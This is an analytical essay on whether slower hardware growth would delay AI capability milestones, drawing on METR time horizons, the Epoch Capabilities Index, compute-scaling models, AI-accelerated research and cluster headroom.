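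Doublings aren't equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose with human working time overall but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 began at about 4 minutes in 2023, so several of the doublings since then were easy. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizon grew exponentially, but a longer gap between doublings after the 30-minute mark could reflect harder steps instead of slower progress.

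The measure also has too few long tasks for the most capable models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and in January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

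In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

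Work by many agents is hard to measure in this framework. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The Navier–Stokes proof presumably falls between a collection of separate problems and one long task, and there is no obvious way to assign it a length.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies the method of Ho and colleagues to 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty using models that took several of them. Harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models after easier ones saturate, so the index stays useful longer than any single test. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Unlike hours of work, the index's units have no everyday meaning.

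From the scores and dates that Epoch AI publishes, one can time each five-point step:

| Score | First model to reach it | Release date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 464 |
| 135 | o1-mini and o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| 140 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 |
| 145 | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 |
| 150 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
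| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 133 |

GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so the step to 165 took at most 146 days.

The biggest change in the table came with reasoning models, beginning with o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. A record-compute rule would miss this change, because the o1 models stood out more for how OpenAI trained them and how much computation they used while answering than for the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration in the time horizon and in a mathematics index but none in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures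 that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results.

The gaps since September 2024 have gradually lengthened from 96 days to 133, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 155 by 0.07 points, with a 90% interval of 153.0 to 157.2. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, GPT-5.3 Codex would have been the first to pass 155, 56 days later, and the last two gaps would have been 182 and 77 days.

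It also matters whose models we time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's ECI progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI's public scores show a broadly similar 1.7-fold acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and 22.4 points a year from then until June 2026. Over the same dates, growth in the best score from any developer accelerated only 1.2-fold. Some of Anthropic's gain was catching up with OpenAI, so if we followed only one company, we could mistake its catching up for a change in the pace of the field.

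### Circularity

If we choose milestones by training compute, slower compute growth lengthens the intervals by definition. Suppose each milestone is a run k times as large as the last and the largest runs grow by a factor g a year. Then

interval in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If each milestone is a tenfold increase in the compute used for training runs, and that compute grows fivefold a year, milestones come about 17 months apart. If the exponential growth rate halves, so that compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the gap becomes 34 months. The gap would lengthen even if the extra compute didn't improve the models, so this can't be evidence that hardware drives progress.

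Some widely used datasets have this problem to different degrees. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines "frontier" models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, so that list is useless for this purpose. Its list of "notable" models is only partly circular. One of its criteria is a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, which would put the threshold at $5 million or more. For large model families, the database also favours the version that used the most compute.

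The two criteria can even bias the gaps in opposite directions. If the largest runs stopped growing, few new models would enter the top ten, so the gaps between frontier models would lengthen. The 1% threshold would also stop rising, so more developers could meet it, and the gaps between models notable for their cost would probably shorten.

### Release dates and missing models

Companies decide when to release a model and what to call it. Many people expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was almost 29 months. If OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5", the gap would have been less than 24 months with the same technology. Competition from Anthropic's coding models also gave OpenAI a reason, unrelated to hardware, to release GPT-5 quickly.

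How often a company releases models can also change the dates. Once a company is able to pass a given score, it will do so sooner if it releases a model every month than if it releases one every year. Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing a straight line between the scores of successive record models and reading off the score for each day.

Some models are missing altogether. METR doesn't measure every important release, and as of May 2026 it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Sevilla and colleagues had little data on closed commercial systems. If companies keep their best models private for longer, public milestones will come later even if underlying progress is unchanged.

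### A definition for testing

Equal steps on the ECI are the best milestones for testing the hardware claim. Each milestone would be the date when a publicly released model from any developer first reaches the next multiple of five points. Compute plays no part in choosing the milestones. In the model of Ho and colleagues, steady exponential growth in compute and steady algorithmic progress together raise capability by the same amount each year. The intervals between milestones should then stay constant, and a real slowdown should lengthen them.

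Researchers should estimate each crossing date by interpolation:

date = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (s − s₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁)

Here, s is the target score, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the record models just below and above it, released on t₁ and t₂. Interpolation dates the 155-point step to 10 December 2025. If GPT-5.2 Pro had scored a tenth of a point less, the date would be 12 December, instead of jumping by eight weeks. Interpolation doesn't remove errors of two or three points in the scores, so it is worth repeating the analysis with ten-point steps and with doublings of the time horizon. Researchers should also fix the version of the index and the step size before looking at the hardware data, because METR's change of tasks shows how easily a revision can make a slowdown appear or disappear.

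The main drawback of this definition is that Epoch AI's longest version of the series starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, too late to cover the slowdowns in TOP500 growth in 2008 and 2013. For those periods there is little alternative to a list of notable systems, which should leave out models that qualify only through training cost. The definition also excludes AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the Navier–Stokes proof, which many people would name as milestones before any five-point step on an index.

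Even for language models, the ECI covers only part of what people want from AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that led the ECI.

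## The argument from slower hardware to later milestones

The case that slower growth in machine performance delays milestones rests on four premises:

1. A model's capability rises with effective compute.
2. The performance of the largest available machine limits training compute.
3. When machine performance falls behind its old trend, nothing else makes up the shortfall.
4. Milestones lie at roughly equal distances on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, so each takes about the same multiple of the effective compute behind the last.

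Let D be the distance between two milestones, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute has to rise. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic progress is a factor a, then

interval in years = D ÷ (ln g + ln a)

Suppose compute grows 4.2× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 12.6× a year, and if each milestone takes a 12.6-fold increase (D = ln 12.6 ≈ 2.53), one arrives every year. If compute growth falls to 1.5× a year, a little faster than growth at the top of the TOP500 since 2013, but algorithms still improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 4.5× a year and a milestone arrives every 2.53 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 1.7 years. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion, to about 1.4× a year, the interval becomes about 3.5 years.

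Since the range that Epoch AI gives for algorithmic progress runs from 2× to 50× a year, the table repeats the calculation for different rates, with milestones one year apart before the slowdown:

| Algorithmic progress per year before the slowdown | Interval if algorithms are unaffected | Interval if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 3× | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
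| 10× | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 50× | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |

So it matters more whether algorithmic progress depends on compute than how fast it is.

The formula also fits the five-point steps on the ECI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 25 points apart on that index and 1.05 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues. By their estimate of the return to compute, a five-point step requires about 3.5 times as much effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, a step should take about 134 days. The last four took 113 to 133 days. This agreement is not independent evidence, because the estimates come from many of the same scores. If compute growth fell to 1.5× a year, a step would take about 210 days with algorithmic progress unchanged, or about 530 days if it slowed in proportion.

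### Why algorithms might slow in proportion

Whitfill and colleagues argue for the proportional slowdown. They write Y for METR's time horizon, C for training compute, A for the factor by which better algorithms multiply it, and E for the compute that researchers use for experiments. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. The second is a standard economic model of research, in which λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It leaves out researchers, on the assumption that compute rather than labour limits research.

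Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If algorithms improve too fast for the growth in experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the reverse happens. The two sides settle where they grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. The adjustment takes months at recent growth rates and would take somewhat longer after a slowdown.

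The first equation then gives the growth of the time horizon:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. If a company divides its research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in fixed shares, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

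The time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was also constant, meaning that each doubling of the horizon required the same multiple of effective compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time between horizon doublings.

They tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If it is, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family, with the same slope in both. A single slope fitted 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

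The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the biggest ones with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The estimated γ was 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The fit is good, but two families are a small sample, and most of the horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks. The check also covers only the link from training compute to capability. Because it compares finished models of different sizes, it can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments slows the discovery of algorithms. That assumption lengthens the interval from 1.7 to 3.5 years.

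Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the second equation, alongside compute. With staff numbers still growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference supports their result, although the calculation assumes that any increase in labour comes from hiring people and not from AI.

The forecasts combine estimates of OpenAI's past compute, based on its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with the company's spending projections to 2030. The projected delay for month-long tasks is four years at 50% reliability (from 2029 to 2033) and seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts out shorter, so it has further to go when compute growth slows. Any slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, so an estimated delay means little unless we also know the milestone.

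The forecasts are sensitive to the assumption that successive milestones are separated by equal multiples of compute. A curve on which γ falls as compute rises fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Later milestones would also take larger multiples of compute, so the time between milestones could lengthen even without a hardware slowdown.

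### A tenfold cut in compute

The AI Futures Model, which the team behind AI 2027 developed for its forecasts, gives an estimate for a different case, in which a company loses 90% of its R&D compute. In the median simulation, progress is about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

This estimate compares two paths, neither of which has growing compute. On the first, compute and labour stop growing when the company reaches some milestone. On the second, compute drops to a tenth of its level at that moment and stays there. The second path takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone. This doesn't mean progress would be six times slower than today's, because compute is growing today.

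The estimate also does not apply directly to a fall in growth from 4.2× to 1.5× a year. After about 2.2 years, such a fall would leave compute at a tenth of its old trend, but compute would still be growing.

The simulation treats effective compute as a stock that a company adds to each year. A new algorithm makes future computation more valuable but doesn't improve computation already done. Right after the cut, the company adds a tenth as much each year, so progress is ten times slower. It then partly recovers as better algorithms arrive. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor r, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the lasting slowdown N is approximately

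N = (r × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

With the illustrative values β = 1 and r = 3.6, N is 6. If ideas barely get harder to find, β is near zero and the slowdown is about r. If they get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. The company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, so it has to discover more of the difficult ideas.

This model takes as an input how strongly research effort depends on compute. Its developers estimated this by polling AI researchers, so the model's result isn't separate evidence that the dependence is strong. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the current rate of software progress. The timing of the cut matters less. When it comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median slowdown is about five.

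### Getting more training out of the same machines

Training compute can grow faster than machine performance for as long as utilisation or training time keeps rising. Typical utilisation could at most double or triple. Training time has contributed more. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

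Making training runs longer eventually stops helping, because a developer who starts later has better chips and algorithms. Suppose a company must finish a model by a fixed date, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous annual rate q. A run of L years uses the technology available L years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−qL), which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ q. If algorithms improve 3× a year and chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35×, q is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months.

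This is also Epoch AI's median estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continues, training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then fall by a factor of 1.4, from 4.2× to 3× in the worked example. In that example, the interval between milestones would rise from 12 months to about 14, even if machine performance grew as fast as before.

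Slower hardware progress makes longer training runs worthwhile. If chips stopped improving, the best length would rise from 8.6 months to about 11, a gain of 27%. But machines that improve 1.5× a year instead of 4.2× fall behind the old trend by a further factor of 2.8 every year, so a 27% gain makes up for only about three months of the slowdown. If algorithmic progress also fell to 1.4× a year, runs of about three years would be worthwhile, but runs that long would themselves delay new models.

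A company that trains one model across several sites can use more chips than its largest cluster holds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, more than eight times the 200,000 chips in Colossus. An eightfold gain would make up for about two years of the shortfall, although a company that used all its chips for one run would have none left to serve customers or run experiments.

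A less drastic option is to move compute from experiments to training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Raising that share to 50% would make the largest run five times as big and cover about a year and a half. It would also cut compute for experiments by nearly half, which would slow algorithmic progress if Whitfill and colleagues are right.

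Frontier developers also use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can increase their share for some time. Training runs can grow further by using spare capacity on existing machines. All these gains eventually run out, but together they could keep milestones on schedule for several years after machine performance slows. The premise that machines limit training compute is therefore much more likely to hold over a decade than over two years.

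### Compute spent after training

Better post-training can also make up for slower hardware. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for initial training to reasoning methods, and this reduction would offset about 2.2 years of the shortfall in the worked example.

Reasoning models may have sped up progress rather than causing a single jump, since the best ECI scores have risen faster since they arrived. No comparable jump in the growth of training compute explains this. Milestones came closer together for a reason that has little to do with the size of the largest cluster, and a similar change could hide the effect of a hardware slowdown.

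However, training models to reason and running them also takes chips. Post-training was able to grow quickly partly because it started small. A developer that uses 1% as much compute for post-training as for initial training, as in Epoch AI's example, can increase post-training compute a hundredfold before the two match, even if hardware stops improving. After that, post-training can't grow much faster than the company's total compute, so slower hardware growth limits it too. The same limit applies to the compute used to generate answers.

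### Algorithms that need scale

Better algorithms are the most obvious way to make up for slower hardware. In the worked example, algorithms would have to improve 8.4× a year instead of 3× to keep milestones one year apart, which is about 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

Better algorithms will be less able to make up for slower hardware growth if the best ones work well only with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs the gains in the initial training of language models between 2012 and 2023. The improvements it covers multiply efficiency 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.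 Both help more in larger training runs, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only twentyfold.

Under this mechanism, researchers may discover just as much, but their discoveries help less because the training runs are smaller. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, slower compute growth means fewer experiments and fewer discoveries. If we assume that 88% of algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth and the rest continues unchanged, the interval in the worked example becomes about 3.1 years, much closer to 3.5 than to 1.7.

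The 88% figure extrapolates far beyond the small experiments behind it, and it leaves out reasoning and other advances since 2023. Anson Ho credits better training data with much of the progress. If better data helps models of every size, progress depends less on scale than this calculation suggests.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports similar results from another team. On a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a combination of three techniques that work at any size reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates that the Transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

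Small experiments can also fail to show that an idea is useful. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, looked unimpressive in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became valuable once models were much larger.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most outsiders can get. This is a fair answer for outsiders, but less convincing for a leading company whose compute is still growing, but more slowly, since it could keep running experiments of the same size.

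The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides some evidence for both views. It trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Better techniques clearly made up for a large difference in compute. Josephson notes, though, that the most valuable techniques work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a lot of computing.

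### AI doing the research

AI systems now do part of the research, which could speed up algorithmic progress enough to offset slower hardware. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration METR found is 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of its current level.

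If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at roughly two to three times. That would offset the slowdown in the worked example, which requires a speedup of 1.9 times, provided the faster improvement continued when compute grew more slowly.

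Even a very large increase in research labour might give a much smaller increase in progress if compute doesn't keep up, because researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. By Cotra's calculation, if labour and experimental compute matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

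Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute probably did keep up. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting this increase puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so multiplying labour alone by ten speeds up progress 3.5 times, while multiplying both by ten speeds it up ten times. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use a separate share of the budget. However, Anthropic's incentive to buy compute is weaker evidence of an increase than a record of how much it used would be.

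A simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company may just have been late to train reasoning on a large scale. In a comment added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its findings, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's earlier acceleration, since the agents were not yet good enough.

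METR's estimate is uncertain in other ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to compute.

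Even so, a real doubling in the pace of progress would be hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress speeds up only if compute growth does. If Anthropic's R&D compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing sixteenfold a year to double the pace. The model explicitly excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve one another ever faster without more hardware. Even a smaller contribution from AI labour would weaken the result that the pace of progress is proportional to compute growth.

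Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration with compute and human labour held fixed. They calculate that this would require each additional ECI point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising. Below 15%, AI still speeds up research, but with fixed inputs the growth rate falls over time. If these figures are right, AI could reduce the delay from a hardware slowdown but could not yet remove it permanently.

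The main unknown is how well AI labour can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree sharply about this. One attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's experience can't answer the question either, because its compute has been growing rapidly throughout. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

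## How long hardware is available before a frontier model is trained on it

If machine performance starts to grow more slowly, milestones won't slow down at once. Developers order clusters years in advance, and the largest training run has usually needed only part of the largest machine. To know when an effect should appear, we have to separate four lags:

- Lead time is the time from the decision to build computing capacity to its first use.
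- The chip lag is the time from a chip's launch to the release of a frontier model that a developer trained on it.
- The cluster lag is the time from a cluster's start-up to the release of a model that a developer trained there.
- The first-feasible lag is the time from the date when the fastest listed machine could have done a training run in 90 days to the date when somebody actually did it. Companies seldom publish training dates, so release dates usually have to stand in for them.

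xAI's Grok 3 shows how far apart these can be. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 chips to 2 September 2024. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, which gives a cluster lag of 168 days. Most of the chips were H100s, which NVIDIA had announced in March 2022, so the chip lag was 35 months. Both "under six months" and "almost three years" are correct answers to the question of how long the hardware had been available.

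The start-up dates are uncertain. xAI says it doubled Colossus in 92 days, which would mean the second 100,000 chips started up in early December 2024, but Epoch AI dates them to 17 February 2025, the day Grok 3 came out. Pilz and colleagues usually had to rely on the first public report of a cluster, and expect most of their dates to be a few weeks or months late, which would make the cluster lag look shorter than it was.

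Training can take up most of the time between a cluster's announcement and a model's release when that gap is short. Meta announced two clusters of about 24,600 H100s each in March 2024, and Pilz and colleagues presume that it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on one of them. Meta released the model in July, just over four months later. Training used 30.8 million chip-hours, which would take 78 days on 16,384 chips.

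Other models took longer to come out. AI 2027 dates GPT-4's training to three months in mid-2022, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. Mistral Large is unusual because its French developer probably trained it on a public supercomputer, Italy's Leonardo. That machine was on the TOP500 in November 2022, 15 months before the model came out.

### When the fastest machine could first have done the job

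To estimate a model's first-feasible date, we divide its training compute by the number of seconds in 90 days, about 7.78 million. This gives the average speed needed to finish training in 90 days. We then find the first TOP500 list whose top-ranked system reached that speed on Linpack.

| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Speed needed | First list with a fast enough leader | Lag to release | Leader's speed at release ÷ speed needed |
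|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 60 gigaFLOP/s | November 1993 | 19 years | 270,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 27 petaFLOP/s | June 2013 | 4 years | 3.4 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 190 teraFLOP/s | November 2005 | 13 years | 740 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 40 petaFLOP/s | June 2016 | 4 years | 3.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 exaFLOP/s | none by November 2026 | – | 0.4 |

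(The figure for AlphaGo Zero is GPT-3's divided by 1.5, the ratio that Sevilla and colleagues report.)

AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, has by far the longest lag. The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, missed the required speed by about 1%. Alex Krizhevsky eventually trained the model in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Cheap graphics cards mattered much more to AlexNet's timing than growth at the top of the TOP500. Slower growth there in the 2000s could hardly have delayed AlexNet, because the fastest machine had far more speed than it needed.

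The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. AlphaGo Zero came out 16 months before GPT-2, but its lag is nine years shorter because DeepMind used about 140 times as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-2. So the lag depends heavily on how much a developer spends on one model.

For GPT-4, the answer depends on whether speed is measured in 64-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine, the current leader, would need 111 days to do the training at its 64-bit Linpack speed. If the top speed keeps growing 1.38× a year, a listed machine should reach 2.7 exaFLOP/s in 2027, about four years after GPT-4's release. But OpenAI didn't train GPT-4 with 64-bit numbers. The American machine Frontier, which took first place in June 2022, has a 16-bit peak of 14.4 exaFLOP/s and could have done the training in about six weeks at 40% utilisation. By the 16-bit measure, then, a fast enough machine topped the list at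 roughly the time OpenAI was training GPT-4.

The same calculation shows how quickly training runs caught up with public machines. Summit, which took first place in June 2018, could have trained GPT-3 in under three days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, so it had about 34 times the performance needed for a 90-day run. Frontier had only about twice the performance needed for GPT-4, and LineShine isn't far ahead of Frontier. TOP500 lists LineShine at 7.92 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision version of Linpack, and training GPT-4 at that rate would take a month.

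Often nobody could have trained the model on its first-feasible date, because the data or method did not exist yet. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, which researchers first published in 2009. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit opened only five months before GPT-2's first-feasible date. Google's researchers published the Transformer, GPT-3's basic design, in June 2017. That was a year after the first machine fast enough for GPT-3, so only about three years of GPT-3's lag came after the design was public.

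Memory and software would have caused trouble too. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and training it in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 24 gigabytes. Each node of BlueGene/L, the leader in November 2005, had half a gigabyte. Engineers would have had to split the model across about 50 nodes, and the software that makes this routine appeared only around 2019. Moving data can also be much slower than arithmetic. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends mainly on memory and communication, LineShine reaches 22 petaFLOP/s, 1% of its Linpack speed. Training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which supercomputers do well, so it should run below Linpack speed but much closer to it than to HPCG speed.

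If training ran at half Linpack speed, GPT-2's date would move to November 2007 and AlphaGo Zero's to June 2016. The dates for AlexNet and GPT-3 wouldn't change, because the machines that first met their requirements were more than twice as fast as necessary. The table is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a 19-year lag from a four-year one, but differences of two or three years between models mean little.

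### Headroom in the private clusters

Frontier models since 2019 are more usefully compared with the clusters that companies own. Headroom is the performance of the largest available machine divided by the performance the largest training run needs. Pilz and colleagues estimated the performance needed by dividing each run's training compute by its duration and assuming 40% utilisation. Where a developer hadn't published the duration, they took it from the trend for large models.

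Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The performance needed grew 3.4× a year and the clusters' performance grew 3.0×, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). If it is real, the tenfold margin is shrinking by about 12% a year and would take about 18 years to disappear.

A sudden slowdown in cluster growth would use it up much faster. Let H be the headroom, n the yearly growth factor of the performance that the largest runs need, and g that of the clusters. Then

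years until headroom runs out = ln H ÷ (ln n − ln g)

With H = 10 and n = 3.4, if cluster growth fell to 1.5× a year, the largest runs would not be affected for 2.30 ÷ (1.22 − 0.41), or about 2.8 years. If clusters stopped growing, developers could keep to the old trend for 1.9 years. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the clusters, unless developers ran them for longer.

So a hardware slowdown could have no visible effect on milestones for two or three years, and someone who checked after 18 months would find no delay. However, the factor of ten probably overstates how long developers could wait.

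Part of this headroom comes from how Pilz and colleagues measured performance. They used each cluster's highest speed among 32-, 16- and 8-bit precision, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. They don't know when developers began to train widely at 8 bits. For a 16-bit run, the headroom could be closer to a factor of five.

Companies also need their clusters for other work. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training in 2024, 33% for serving users and 20% for generating synthetic training data. Experiments took 4%, and the rest went to monitoring and research assistance. These are rough guesses, and they are hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, although AI 2027's training category is broader and includes post-training. If a company could spare 40% of its largest cluster for one run,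 a nominal headroom of ten would fall to four, and correcting for 16-bit training as well would reduce it to two.

| Headroom | Clusters grow 2× a year | Clusters grow 1.5× a year | Clusters stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 4 | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

Most developers have even less headroom, because the largest cluster may belong to a rival. In Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, Meta's Prometheus was first in late May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and Meta was its only user. Google's largest site in that record had 310,000. A developer's chips may also be split among several sites. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 from at least three suppliers, with about 100,000 in one well-connected cluster.

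Some of these limits are flexible. Clusters can change users. By mid-2026, for example, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which its competitor xAI had built. An internal network that is too slow for a large run is also fairly easy to fix, since Pilz and colleagues put the cost of an upgrade at 10–20% of the cluster's total cost. And a company that badly wanted a larger model could cut back on serving users for a few months, though it would lose revenue.

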